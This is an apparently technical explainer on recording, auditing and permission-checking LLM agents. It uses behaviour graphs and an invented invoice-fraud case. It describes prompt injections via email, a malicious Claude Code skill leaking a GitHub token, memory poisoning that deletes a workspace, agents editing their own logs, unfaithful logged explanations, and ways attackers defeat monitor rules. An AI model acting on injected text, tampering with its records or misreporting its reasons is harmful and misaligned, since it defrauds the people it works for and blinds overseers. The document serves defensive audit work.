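Some teams log only the model's inputs and outputs. Levine and colleagues describe a case in which such logs missed the harm entirely. Datadog's researchers analysed a malicious Claude Code skill (a package of instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of task) and reproduced its behaviour in a controlled test.

Claude Code lets a skill include commands that run while the program prepares the skill's text for the model. This skill used one of them to obtain the user's GitHub access token, which works much like a password, and send it to an address the attacker controlled. The model refused to run the skill when it received the text, but the token had already been sent.

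The input log for this run would contain the skill's text, and the output log would contain a refusal. An analyst with only those two logs would probably count the run as a successful defence. The test covers one skill in one product, so we can't infer from it how common such leaks are, but it does show that prompts and replies are not a complete record.

A kernel monitor should have recorded the command and the connection, since both came from the agent's own process. It would have had trouble linking them to a cause, because AgentSight's timing and text matching both start from a model reply, and the model hadn't replied yet. The operator would see that the agent sent something out, but would have no exchange with the model to link it to.

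### The logs of the services an agent calls

Mail servers, payment systems and code repositories usually keep their own logs. The invoice company's payment log includes the amount and the receiving account, both of which the default spans omit. The agent doesn't run the payment system, so this log is still useful when the agent's own records are incomplete or false.

A service log starts when a request arrives, so it can't include what the agent read beforehand, such as an email. If the agent uses a person's login, the log also can't show which of them made the request. Levine and colleagues add that files in a software project can make a coding agent run code before the developer has typed a prompt, and the service may log that activity under the developer's name too.

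These logs take little extra work to create if the service keeps them anyway. The effort goes into collecting them, converting their formats, and giving agents their own identities so that the account name shows which agent acted.

### Joining the records

To follow the invoice payment from email to bank, an analyst must connect records from several systems. Traces link these records through shared identifiers. Every span includes the identifier of its trace and a link to the span that started it.

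By default, an agent and a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server produce separate traces, with nothing to link them. To connect the traces, the client can include its identifiers in the messages it sends. MCP has adopted a convention for this, which puts a field called "traceparent" in each message's metadata. The field contains a trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span and a flag for whether the sender is keeping the trace. The server then files its own span under the client's. OpenObserve points out that this method works for local connections as well as over the web, because the field is inside the message.

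The server has to read the field. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, had to patch private parts of version 1 of the official MCP package to make servers do this, but version 2 passes the identifiers on without patches. A company with both old and new servers can therefore expect some traces to end at the client.

Many service logs contain no trace identifier. Analysts can instead match records by account, time and details such as the amount, which works for one large payment but becomes guesswork if two runs pay the same supplier within a minute. Matching is more reliable if the payment request includes the trace identifier and the payment system saves it. Once the identifiers match, software can also turn the records into a behaviour graph.

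### What sampling loses

Traces take up space, so many systems keep only a fraction of them, a practice called sampling. Keeping one run in ten gives a good estimate of average speed. Sampling works much less well for security, because the system may discard the only run that shows a problem.

If the invoice company keeps a random tenth of its traces, there is a 90% chance that it has lost the trace of the fraudulent payment. Attacks that span several runs are even harder to reconstruct. To investigate the planted instruction, the company needs the traces of both the session in which the file was written and the session in which an agent followed the instruction, and the same random sampling would keep both only 1% of the time.

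Choosing which traces to keep is better than picking at random, but the choice is often made too early. OpenTelemetry lists attributes that software should supply when a span begins, so that a sampler can use them. For a tool call, it lists only the name of the operation. At that point there is no result yet, nor any sign that something went wrong. A system can instead store all the spans until the task ends and then decide which to keep. For an agent that pays thirty invoices a day, it is simplest to keep everything.

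Sampling can also leave only part of a record. Some software uploads prompts and replies to separate storage, and OpenTelemetry recommends that it do so even when the sampler drops the span. The email with the hidden lines might then remain in the content store, while the span that linked it to a payment is gone.

### Where to store the record

Framework monitoring relies on the agent not tampering with it. The recording code usually runs on the same machine as the agent, often under the same account. If the log is a local file and the agent can run shell commands, it may be able to edit or delete the log. It might also change the monitoring settings. In VS Code Copilot, for instance, separate settings control whether recording is on, whether the records include prompt content, and where they are sent.

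This can happen even if the agent isn't hostile. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, the patching agent deleted firewall logs because an insider asked it to clean them up. An attacker could use prompt injection to ask an agent to do the same to its own trace.

Records should therefore leave the machine as soon as the software creates them, and go to a store where the agent's account can add entries but can't change or remove them. The agent should never handle the credentials for managing that store. This protects records that have already arrived, but an agent can still switch off further recording, so there should be an alert when records from a running agent stop unexpectedly.

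Moving the recorder outside the agent also helps. Zheng and colleagues call the points where AgentSight collects data "tamper-proof", which seems too strong, because an agent with administrator rights on the machine could probably disable the monitor. None of their three case studies includes an agent trying to do so. The claim is more convincing for an agent that runs under a restricted account.

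A compromised program can send invented spans or attach another task's trace identifier to its own spans, and secure storage will preserve these false records. The best check is to compare records that different systems made independently. If the payment log lists thirty-one payments but the traces contain only thirty calls to the payment tool, someone should look for the missing call.

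## How is a behaviour graph built and used to audit an agent?

Software can build a behaviour graph from an agent's records. Each input, decision, action and affected resource is a node, and links run from each node to those that followed from it. An auditor can trace the links back from a harmful action to a possible source, or forward from a suspicious input to see what it led to.

### Why a list of events isn't enough

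Suppose a log shows that an agent deleted a file. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* that the user may have asked for the deletion, or a poisoned document may have led the agent to it. The log entry looks the same either way. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs to know what task the agent had and what it had read, but the relevant step may be recorded hundreds of lines earlier or in another session.

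Security teams already use graphs to investigate ordinary computers. *Minos* (2026), a paper on tracing attacks backwards, describes the usual form, in which the nodes are processes and files, and the links are events such as one process starting another or opening a file. This works well for ordinary software because its code determines what it does with each input. But an agent's next step depends on how a language model interprets text, and a graph of processes and files has no node for the agent's task or its decisions.

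Li and colleagues list six questions that an audit of an agent should answer: where the risk entered, how it developed during the run, whether it persisted, whether it spread to other agents, why it triggered a harmful action, and what damage followed. They graded nine existing kinds of record, from plain logs to traces and process graphs, and concluded that none answers all six questions directly. They also gave their own design full marks, so the grades are better read as an explanation of the design's purpose than as a test of it.

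### The structure of Agent-BOM

Their design is called Agent-BOM, after the "bill of materials" that lists the components of a piece of software. It defines the graph of an agent system as

B = (A, V, E, α)

where A is the set of agents, V is the set of nodes, E is the set of links (each an ordered pair of nodes), and α is a function that attaches security details to nodes and links.

The nodes fall into two layers. The layer of fixed capabilities contains what exists before a run starts: the agent, its code, model, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. The layer of runtime states contains what appears during a run. An external node holds incoming content, such as a user's message or a document. Other nodes hold the goal as the agent understood it, the context it assembled, its reasoning, its decision, its action, and the observation that came back.

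Four families of links connect these nodes.

| Family | What it connects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structural dependency | An agent and its parts | `has_prompt`, `uses_model`, `loads_tool` |
| Runtime evolution | One state and a later one | `flows_to`, `influences`, `emits` |
| Cross-layer binding | A state and the capability it uses or changes | `selects`, `invokes`, `reads_from`, `writes_to` |
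| Cross-agent propagation | One agent and another | `sends_to`, `delegates_to`, `shares_memory_with` |

Agent-BOM differs from a trace with an inventory beside it mainly in its cross-layer links. If an agent saves an instruction to memory on Monday and acts on it on Thursday, the two sessions have separate traces. In the graph, Monday's session has a `writes_to` link to the memory node and Thursday's has a `reads_from` link to the same node, so an auditor can follow the path from one session to the other.

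The security attributes include the source of the content, how much the operator trusts it, whether anyone has tampered with it, where a tool's parameters came from, whether a person confirmed the action, and what changed in the outside world. Without them, the graph would show how a file was deleted but not whether anyone had the authority to delete it.

To build a graph, Li and colleagues first read the agent's code and settings to create the fixed layer. They then convert logs of model calls, tool calls and file access into runtime nodes. Ordinary logs don't show how the agent assembled its context, so they add code to the agent framework to record this. Finally, they connect the nodes and attach the attributes.

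### An audit rule in four parts

Each Agent-BOM audit rule has the form

R = ⟨v_entry, P_back, P_fwd, C⟩

The entry point, v_entry, is the node or link where something looks wrong. The backward trace, P_back, follows links upstream from there to find a source, such as an untrusted document. The forward trace, P_fwd, follows links downstream to check whether the problem affected anything. The conditions for judgement, C, combine the attributes of the nodes and links with the shape of the path. If the path meets all the conditions, the rule reports a violation.

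The two traces reduce false alarms in different ways. A strange instruction in an email that the agent read and ignored has an untrusted source but no harmful effect. A large deletion that the user requested has an effect but no untrusted source. A detector that looked only at single events would flag either case, while a rule that requires both an untrusted source and a harmful effect can ignore them.

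Li and colleagues wrote ten such rules, one for each entry in the security project OWASP's list of agent risks. Their rule for tool misuse starts at a tool, traces back to the decision or action that triggered it and the context behind that trigger, then traces forward to the resulting observation. The rule reports misuse under three conditions: the tool's parameters are dangerous, untrusted content or abnormal feedback influenced the choice of tool or the parameters, and the effects outside the agent went beyond the original task.

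### The invoice payment as a graph

The invoice agent needs six nodes in the fixed layer: the agent, its model, its system prompt, and its tools for reading email, looking up suppliers and sending payments. Five structural links connect the agent to the other nodes.

The table lists the runtime nodes for the fraudulent payment, with invented account numbers. It leaves out the minor decisions to read the email and look up the supplier.

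| No. | Type | Content | Links onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | External | Notice that an invoice has arrived; trusted | Flows to 2 |
| 2 | Goal | Pay the supplier what the company owes | Influences 3 |
| 3 | Action | Read the email | Invokes the email tool; flows to 4 |
| 4 | External | The email with its hidden lines; from outside the company, untrusted | Flows to 5 |
| 5 | Context | The goal and the email | Influences 6; flows to 8 |
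| 6 | Action | Look up the supplier | Invokes the lookup tool; emits 7 |
| 7 | Observation | Approved supplier; account on file ends in 4471 | Flows to 8 |
| 8 | Context | The goal, the email and the supplier's record | Influences 9 and 10 |
| 9 | Reasoning | Any explanation that the model logged | Influences 10 |
| 10 | Decision | Pay the account ending in 9035 | Selects the payment tool; transitions to 11 |
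| 11 | Action | Send the payment to 9035; no human confirmation | Invokes the payment tool; emits 12 |
| 12 | Observation | Payment accepted; the money is in account 9035 | None |

The tool-misuse rule starts at the payment tool, a fixed node with a link from every payment the agent has made, so the auditor uses the trace identifier to pick out action 11. Tracing back from this action leads through the decision to the context in node 8, and from there to the supplier's record and the email. The account number in the payment matches the one in the email, not the one in the supplier's record. Tracing forward from the action leads to node 12, which shows that the money has moved.

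The verdict is tool misuse. The first condition, dangerous parameters, holds if the company treats a payment to an unfamiliar account as dangerous, which it should. The second holds because the account number came from an untrusted email. The third holds because the task was to pay the supplier, and the money went to an account the company had never connected with that supplier.

However, the second condition can't by itself separate honest payments from fraudulent ones, because untrusted content influences the parameters of every payment this agent makes. Even on an honest invoice, the amount comes from the email. The condition becomes useful only if the graph tracks each parameter separately, as *Agent-Sentry* (2026) does by linking every argument of a tool call to its sources. The auditor can then require that the account number come from the supplier's record but let the amount come from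 the invoice.

The verdict also doesn't prove fraud. If the supplier really had changed banks and announced it by email, the graph would have the same nodes and links, and the rule would report misuse again. That is the right result for the company, since nobody should change a supplier's bank account based on one email. A confirmation attribute on action 11, recording that a clerk had phoned the supplier, would separate the two cases. The rule therefore tests whether the payment was properly authorised, and people still have to find out who owns account 9035.

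### Four reconstructed attacks

Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM in OpenClaw, an agent system with file access, long-term memory, email and messages between agents. They used GPT-5 as the model and reproduced four attacks based on earlier research, which together covered all ten risks on the OWASP list.

In one attack, the agent received a command to delete its workspace, disguised as a maintenance rule, and saved it to long-term memory as a user preference. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and ran the command, which deleted the workspace. The audit linked the memory write to the later tool call because the same command appeared in both.

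Another attack used a malicious skill disguised as a weather-reporting tool. The researchers installed it and altered the agent's memory so that the skill would run at the start of each session. The skill read sensitive configuration files and sent their contents to an outside address. The graph connected the skill's code, which was in the fixed layer, to the moment the agent ran it.

The remaining two attacks involved several agents. In one, an attacker targeted a team of one planner and two workers by altering the goal sent to one worker, which then passed the wrong roles and tasks to the other. In the other attack, an agent with a malicious system prompt told a second agent that it could send emails without asking the user. The second agent stored this as a user preference and later sent an email without confirmation when a user made an ordinary request for one. The audits traced the first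 problem to the altered goal and the second to the malicious prompt.

These are reconstructions of known attacks and give no detection rate. The researchers chose the attacks, knew where each began, and wrote the rules for the same categories of risk. They report no harmless runs that the rules might have flagged by mistake, no count of missed attacks, and no comparison with an analyst working from ordinary traces. They claim in the abstract that Agent-BOM can "accurately reconstruct" attack chains, but they don't measure accuracy in the evaluation. The evaluation does show that the graph can represent attacks that cross sessions and agents, which a single trace can't.

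Some of the cases were also easier than a real investigation would be. In the attack on the team of agents, the record of the altered message already had an attribute marking an integrity violation, and the audit started there. Setting that attribute required a check that compared the message sent with the message received. An operator without such a check would have the same links but no sign of where to start.

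### What the graph takes on trust

In Agent-BOM, Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can control what the agent reads but cannot compromise the model service, the operating system, the sandbox, or the software that collects and stores the records. The assumption about the recording software is the hardest to meet. If an agent can edit its own log, the graph may contain a coherent path through false records.

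Missing records are a more ordinary problem. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out content, so nodes 4, 7 and 11 of the invoice graph would be empty and the tool-misuse rule could not test any of its conditions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that coarse logs produce incomplete graphs and that wrong attributes can produce ambiguous verdicts. They recommend keeping the raw logs alongside the graph, which omits low-level events by design.

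Someone also has to decide how far to trust each source. The company might reasonably set mail from an approved supplier as trusted. The backward trace would then find no untrusted source, and the rule would allow the fraudulent payment.

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by drawing a graph before the agent runs. *AgentLens* (2026) builds one from the agent's components, marks their known weaknesses, and searches for paths from an outside input to a critical operation, accounting for safeguards along the way. For the invoice agent, this search could reveal that text from any email can reach the payment tool without a check on the account number. This is a posture finding, and the company could have fixed the problem before the email arrived. But a graph of possible paths can't show which one the agent took, so an investigator of the missing money would still need the runtime graph.

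### LEDGER: from a claim back to its evidence

Agent-BOM starts from a suspicious node, whereas *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) starts from a claim the agent makes, such as "the tests pass", and looks for the work that supports it. *LEDGER* is about whether a reviewer can trust an agent's results, and it contains little about attacks.

LEDGER runs beside the agent and builds a graph with three layers. The lowest layer contains trace records, which are copies of messages, tool calls and results with pointers to the original transcript. The middle layer groups these records into evidence nodes, for example by joining a command to its output. Files, tables, plots and code changes get their own evidence nodes. The top layer groups the evidence into phases of work, which are setting the context, planning, inspecting, executing, validating and making a claim.

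Six types of link connect the nodes. A requirement `frames` later work, and a step `uses` or `produces` a file. A result `informs` a later step, `checked_by` links a change to its test, and evidence `supports` a claim. On LEDGER's dashboard, a reviewer can select a claim, follow the links to the files and commands behind it, and open the original records.

Kim and colleagues tried it on two sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In one, the agent cleaned hourly air-quality readings and described the typical daily pattern. The graph linked the final report to its tables and plot, and those to the script that made them. It also showed that the script had failed on its first run because a software package was missing, and that the agent had repaired it.

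In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, and its first version passed its tests. The agent checked how similar functions handle missing nodes only after that, then added a safeguard and wrote another test. The final status reported one passing run. The graph was more useful to a reviewer because it showed which test had covered which behaviour, and therefore how much evidence supported that result.

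For the invoice agent, the reviewer would check the claim that it had paid the supplier. A good LEDGER graph would connect this claim to the payment system's receipt but show no `checked_by` link to a comparison of the account numbers. The reviewer could see from the missing link that the agent had failed to compare them.

The two sessions are demonstrations without measured error rates, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers work faster or find more mistakes with the graph. The graph's reliability also varies by layer, because ordinary code extracts the trace records in a fixed way, but a language model decides how to group them and which links to draw. Kim and colleagues warn that these groupings and links may be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they keep the underlying records and the construction log on the dashboard so reviewers can check the model's choices.

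Like AgentSight's second model, the model that draws the graph reads any text an attacker has planted. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) argues that nothing can make such a graph builder immune to injection. The paper's own builder deliberately reads the agent's whole run and records the agent's "subjective view", including any false attributions the attacker planted. In the invoice example, such a graph might record that the supplier asked for payment to a new account, because the hidden lines contain that claim. An auditor should read the graph as a record of what the agent was led to accept.

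### iCORE: auditing a team by what it can show

When several agents share a task, an auditor also needs to know which work remains and who is responsible for it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, propose a representation called iCORE for this purpose:

X = (G, Q, Π)

The cooperation graph G contains observable actions and their products, such as messages, tool results and partial answers. The obligation graph Q contains each piece of work, with its status and assignee. The audit map Π connects the two by recording which action changed which piece of work, how, and on what evidence.

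The company might split the invoice job among three agents, one to read the email, one to check the bank account and one to pay. Q might list the account check as accepted even if G contains no action that compared the two account numbers. In that case, Π has nothing to support that status, and iCORE reports the work as unsound.

iCORE accepts only evidence from declared observable sources. Private prompts and a model's hidden reasoning may influence what an agent does, but they can't justify a claim about the work unless their effect appears as a recorded action, product or certificate. This is stricter than Agent-BOM, which has a node for reasoning, and it avoids having to decide whether the reasoning is honest.

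The audit produces two scores. Work soundness is the weighted share of the evaluated work whose claims all have valid support. Assignment stability is the weighted share for which no other available agent would do better by more than a set margin, ε. The overall quality score is the average of the two. If three of four equally weighted pieces of work are sound and all four are stably assigned, soundness is 0.75, stability is 1, and the quality score is 0.875. When an audit proposes a repair, it scores the same pieces of work before and after, so agents can't raise the score by deleting a difficult one.

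Zhang and colleagues tested how well monitors with access to different parts of X could find defects in teams of three agents. A small trained network chose the actions in 540 episodes, and a language model chose them in another 108. The table shows F1 scores, which combine missed defects and false alarms; 1 is perfect.

| What the monitor could see | Unsupported work, small network | Poor assignments, small network | Unsupported work, language model | Poor assignments, language model |
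|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only (G) | 0.810 | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.000 |
| Work only (Q) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| The trace, read by a judge | 0.592 | 0.047 | 0.640 | 0.031 |
| G, Q and Π | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores in the bottom row are mostly due to the test's design, which defines defects in terms of the same three parts that this monitor reads. The rows above it are more informative. They show that a monitor can't detect from a record of actions alone that the wrong agent got the job, or from a list of tasks alone that the evidence for a finished task is missing.

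The results also show that detecting a defect doesn't fix it. In the runs with the small network, the average final task score was 0.638 both without a monitor and with a version of iCORE that only monitored. The score rose to 0.789 when iCORE returned its diagnoses to the agents and checked their repairs. With the language model, it rose from 0.356 to 0.667, but an episode took about 17% longer.

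These gains may not carry over to agents at work in a company. The language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is tiny by current standards. It chose from a list of prepared actions instead of solving the problems itself, and it attempted only three of the six kinds of task. iCORE also assumes that the agents cooperate fully, so it is better suited to honest mistakes than to agents under an attacker's influence.

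Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of poor evidence by weakening the validator, the component that checks results, so that it accepted a wrong result 65% of the time. The final task score fell from 1.000 to 0.704, but the quality score fell only from 0.818 to 0.812, so an operator watching only the quality score would have seen little sign of the problem.

### A recorded link is not a cause

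Links with names such as `influences` and `supports` usually record something weaker than causation, such as that one step came after another, or that a piece of text was in the model's context when it made a decision. Node 8 of the invoice graph contains the email, the goal and the supplier's record. All three have a path to the payment, and the links alone don't show which of them the model acted on.

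In the invoice case, the matching account numbers are enough, for practical purposes, to trace the agent's action back to the email. The deletion command in the OpenClaw test was traceable in the same way. Other attacks leave no distinctive text to trace. For example, if the hidden lines had only urged the agent to approve a doubtful invoice, the result would have been a plain "approved".

In *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, Hossain and Haldar (2026) tested how far recorded links can explain attacks. They measured the distance between an injected instruction and a later sensitive action, such as sending an email, in two ways. Sequence distance is the number of steps between them in the log. Influence distance is the length of the shortest path between them once the graph also includes recorded connections, such as the link between saving a note and later retrieving it. If an agent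 writes a note at step 6 and reads it at step 24, the two events are eighteen steps apart in the log but one link apart in the graph.

The researchers ran four models through 360 long tasks and found 454 pairs of an injected instruction and a sensitive action. The influence distance was shorter than the number of steps in 96.9% of the pairs, and in 91.0% after the researchers removed the links between tool calls and their own results. So counting steps often makes an old instruction look more remote than it is. In a set of shorter banking tasks, where agents didn't save notes, the influence distance was shorter in 33.8% of pairs.

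But a short path didn't mean that an attack had worked. The injections succeeded in 68.9% of runs with GPT-4o, 50.0% with GPT-4o mini, 1.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the call-and-result links removed, 41 of the 454 pairs had no shortcut. Even if all 41 came from Sonnet, 48 of that model's 89 pairs still had one, though no attack on it succeeded. Among the GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini pairs, the gap between the two distances didn't independently predict success either. Hossain and Haldar therefore describe their paths as candidate routes of influence and make no claim about causes.

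*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software layer that runs agents and controls what they can affect. The layer links each model call to the resulting tool call, the permission decision, any human approval and the outcome. Zhang calls these links causal but is similarly careful to specify that they record only structural relations between events in the system, and that a complete set of them doesn't show that an action was safe or that the model reasoned correctly. Agent-BOM would benefit from the same limit, because Li and colleagues claim that their graph explains why a path is valid, yet their recording code can't observe how the model weighed the contents of its context.

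An investigator can test for a cause only by changing something and seeing whether the result changes. Zhang contrasts Agent libOS with AttriGuard, a system that replays an agent's run under altered conditions to infer whether a tool call came from the user's request or from untrusted content. The company could do this by giving the invoice agent the same email without the hidden lines and connecting it to a dummy payment tool. It would need to run both versions several times because agents vary from run to run. If the agent almost always pays 9035 with the lines and 4471 without them, the lines caused the change. The test needs the full text of everything the agent read and access to the same model, so it's practical for a serious incident but a lot of work to repeat for every alert.

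A logged explanation can't replace this test, because a model may record a reason that had little to do with its choice. Kim and colleagues cite research on such unfaithful explanations as grounds for checking actions and files instead. The invoice agent might log "paying approved supplier", which is accurate about the supplier but omits the account number. Agent-BOM's tool-misuse rule depends less on these explanations, because it can work from the parameters and the payment record. The privilege-abuse rule starts at a reasoning node that contains an unverified claim to authority, so it has no starting node if the model logs a bland reason or none.

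### Keeping the graph readable

The single payment above needed twelve runtime nodes. At thirty invoices a day, the agent would produce 360 nodes a day, or 5,400 in the fifteen working days before the supplier complained. Nobody can read a drawing of that size, and graphs of operating-system events are far larger. *Minos* treats graph size as a central problem and uses a group of language-model agents to trace backwards from an alert and keep only a compact part of the graph.

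Tracing backward from a payment helps an investigator by reducing the 5,400 nodes to the few that led to it. However, the payment tool and the system prompt connect to every run, so a search that passed freely through them would return all fifteen days of activity. Restricting the search to one session avoids this, but it would also hide an instruction that an earlier session had saved to memory. The search therefore has to cross between sessions at memory and files while staying within one session at tools and prompts.

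Merging nodes also makes a graph easier to read, but it can hide evidence. LEDGER opens with the phases of work, and a reviewer expands a phase to see the steps inside it. If the model that groups the steps puts the email and the supplier's record together under "inspect", the opening view no longer shows that their account numbers conflict. Kim and colleagues suggest showing only the part of the graph around one claim or file by default, and drawing attention to unsupported claims and unchecked files.

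They also propose that the display distinguish between links that come directly from records and links that a model inferred. A solid line could show that the payment tool received account 9035, and a dotted line could mark the inference that the hidden text led the agent to choose it. An analyst with ten minutes to decide whether to suspend an agent could then see which part of the explanation is on record and which part still needs checking.

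## How are agents' permissions set, checked and audited?

An investigator can use a behaviour graph to trace the path from the email to the payment into account 9035, but only after the money has gone. To stop the payment, the company has to limit what the agent can do. It can reduce the rights of the agent's account in each system, such as the right to send payments. It can also write policy rules that a checkpoint outside the model applies to each tool call before it runs.

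### One payment through a policy check

Suppose the company now has such a checkpoint on its gateway. Under a new rule, the agent may pay the account on file by itself, but a clerk must approve payments to any other account. The email with the hidden lines arrives again, and the agent again tries to pay.

The checkpoint identifies the agent from its credentials, then reads the requested action (send a payment) and the arguments (the supplier's name, €8,400 and the account ending in 9035). To apply the rule, it also needs context, here the account number ending in 4471 that the supplier lookup returned a moment earlier. Since the two numbers differ, the checkpoint returns "ask" and records the decision. The payment waits for a clerk.

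The outcome can depend on the order in which the checkpoint applies its rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends trying deny rules first, then allow rules, and sending whatever remains to a person. With that order, if the company forgot to delete its old rule allowing payments to any approved supplier, the payment would go through without a clerk seeing it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a checkpoint for MCP traffic that applies the strictest matching rule instead. The new rule would then apply, because "ask" is stricter than "allow".

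Yan's rules cover kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, so the checkpoint can apply them only if each tool is labelled by kind. Yan had a language model label the tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation that banned one kind of action at a time, the checkpoint let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. An operator with a dozen tools can avoid most of these errors by labelling the tools by hand.

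A checkpoint also needs a rule for missing evidence. If the agent had skipped the supplier lookup, there would be no account on file to compare. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that returns "unknown" in such cases, rather than "allowed" or "violation". In the paper's tests, the monitor blocked both unknown calls and violations, which is a sensible choice for payments.

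### What an auditor needs from the record

Three weeks later, an auditor should be able to repeat the decision from its record. The table shows what that takes, with invented details.

| Part of the record | In this case | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Invoice agent, acting for the accounts department | To know who acted and on whose authority |
| Request | Send €8,400 to the account ending in 9035 | To check the exact arguments |
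| Inputs | Account on file ends in 4471, from the supplier lookup | The supplier's file may have changed since |
| Rule and version | Known accounts only, version 2 | Staff may have rewritten the rule since |
| Decision | Ask | To tell a payment that a rule allowed from one that a person allowed |
| Human approval | Refused by a named clerk at 14:05 | To know who answered, when, and for which request |

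The approval has to apply to the exact arguments, or the agent could get approval to pay one account and then pay another. Hossain and colleagues' design therefore ties each approval to the arguments the person reviewed and checks again if they change.

### Rights granted and rights used

Policy rules matter less if the agent lacks the right to do harm in the first place. One way to find unnecessary rights is to compare what an agent could do with what it did:

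excess permissions = rights granted − rights used in a given period

Suppose the company's systems grant the invoice agent a total of 12 rights, and in the past 30 days it used 4 of them, to read email, look up suppliers, send payments and mark invoices as paid. The excess is the 8 rights it didn't use, or two-thirds of the total.

Google Cloud has a panel that lists agents with excessive permissions and gives details of the permissions they haven't used. Google Cloud says these details let operators adjust an agent's roles "without breaking functionality". This is too optimistic, because an agent may still need a permission it hasn't used. An agent that processes invoices might reopen last year's accounts only in January, or cancel a scheduled payment only when a supplier sends the same invoice twice. If it handles 630 invoices a month (30 a day over 21 working days) and one invoice in a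 thousand requires a particular permission, there is a 53% chance that it won't use that permission all month.

A longer period preserves rights needed for yearly tasks, but also rights that are out of date. Instead of removing a rarely used right, such as the right to cancel payments, the company could require a clerk's approval for each use. The right to change suppliers' bank details is better removed, because paying invoices never requires it.

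The count also doesn't measure how broad each right is. The fraud relied on the agent's right to send payments, which the subtraction doesn't flag because the agent used it every day. The agent needed to pay only certain accounts, but this right let it pay any account.

### Rules that depend on earlier events

Comparing a payment with an earlier lookup requires a rule about the history of the run. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a way to write such rules in formal logic in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Runtime verification checks a program's recorded behaviour against a precise statement of what must or must not happen. Such a rule, unlike a detector that learns from past runs, gives the same result whenever an auditor reruns it on the same record.

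They divide policies into four classes. The examples here are for the invoice agent.

| Class | What the rule depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | The current call alone | Deny any payment over €10,000 |
| Relational history-dependent | Data from earlier in the run | Pay only accounts that earlier account data contained |
| Metric history-dependent | How long ago something happened | Pay only if a clerk approved the payment in the past 24 hours |
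| Content-semantic | What a piece of text means | Don't act on an email that tries to mislead the agent |

The monitor can apply the first three classes if the record contains the necessary data. It can't evaluate the meaning of text, so the last class needs a person or another model.

Kekatos and colleagues' rule for payees would have caught the invoice fraud. In plain words, it raises an alarm if the agent transfers money to a payee that never appeared in earlier account data. In their notation:

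□ ∀p. (transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p))

Here □ means "at every point in the run", ∀p means "for every payee p", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ◆ means "at some point in the past". The printed formula describes the violation, so the monitor fires when an event matches the part in brackets. The same rule written as a requirement would be □ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p)), where the arrow means "only if". For the invoice agent, p is the account ending in 9035. The supplier lookup returned only 4471, so 9035 isn't a known payee and the monitor fires.

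### How well the rules worked

Kekatos and colleagues ran their rules over recordings from two public collections. AgentDojo contains office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers inject text to divert an agent. STAC contains 483 attacks made of steps that each look harmless. The main AgentDojo results come from runs with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

They first tested five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data outside the organisation. They then tested narrower rules, including the one for payees.

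| Rule | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five general rules, STAC | 71.8% | No harmless runs in the collection |
| Five general rules, AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Any unapproved payment, AgentDojo banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee, AgentDojo banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The AgentDojo attack figures count only attacks that succeeded. The general rules did less than their wording suggests. AgentDojo gives the user only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve anything, and the payment rule flags every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same results. They consider a false-alarm rate of 29.3% too high for blocking calls but acceptable for choosing runs for a person to review.

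The payee rule makes better use of the logic because it treats identical calls differently depending on what came before. It missed some attacks that the broader payment rule caught but nearly halved the false alarms, though that comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs. Across 700 such runs pooled from many models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

The rule also depends on the attacker not knowing how it works. The researchers planted one line in each flagged run that listed the attacker's account as a recipient, in the format of real account data. This turned off 94% of the alarms in the banking runs. They then changed the rule to accept an account number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. After this change, the planted line had no effect, and the rule caught the same attacks as before with the same false alarms.

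The fix doesn't help if the attacker can change the data that the lookup returns. Suppose the invoice agent still had its unused right to edit suppliers' bank details. The attacker could use the hidden lines to instruct it to write 9035 into the supplier's record, look up the supplier and pay. The rule would accept the account number because it came from a genuine lookup. Kekatos and colleagues suggest also requiring that a payee was on file before the session began, but they couldn't test this because the recordings lack the necessary fields.

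### What a study of recordings leaves open

Kekatos and colleagues replayed old runs and never blocked a live agent, so their results don't show whether a blocked agent would find another way to cause the same harm, or how many ordinary tasks false alarms would have disrupted. In AgentDojo, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. A live checkpoint could have stopped those attacks, but only if the same rules had fired in time.

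The recordings also contain no clock times, so the researchers tested rules with time limits only on logs they had written themselves. In one test, the monitor allows an export 12 hours after the user's consent but reports an identical export after 48 hours as a violation. This shows the monitor can apply such a rule, but not how often the rule would catch anything in practice.

One proposal for making better tests possible is to record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the data source, any approval, and the system's state before and after. The list has no field for the decision or the rule version, so a company using it for audits would have to add both.

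Hossain and colleagues ran agents with a monitor that could block their actions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and for one agent it cut the share of unsafe effects that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%, while slightly impairing ordinary tasks. They designed both the monitor and the test, so results could well be worse with a company's own agents.

### Who delegated the task?

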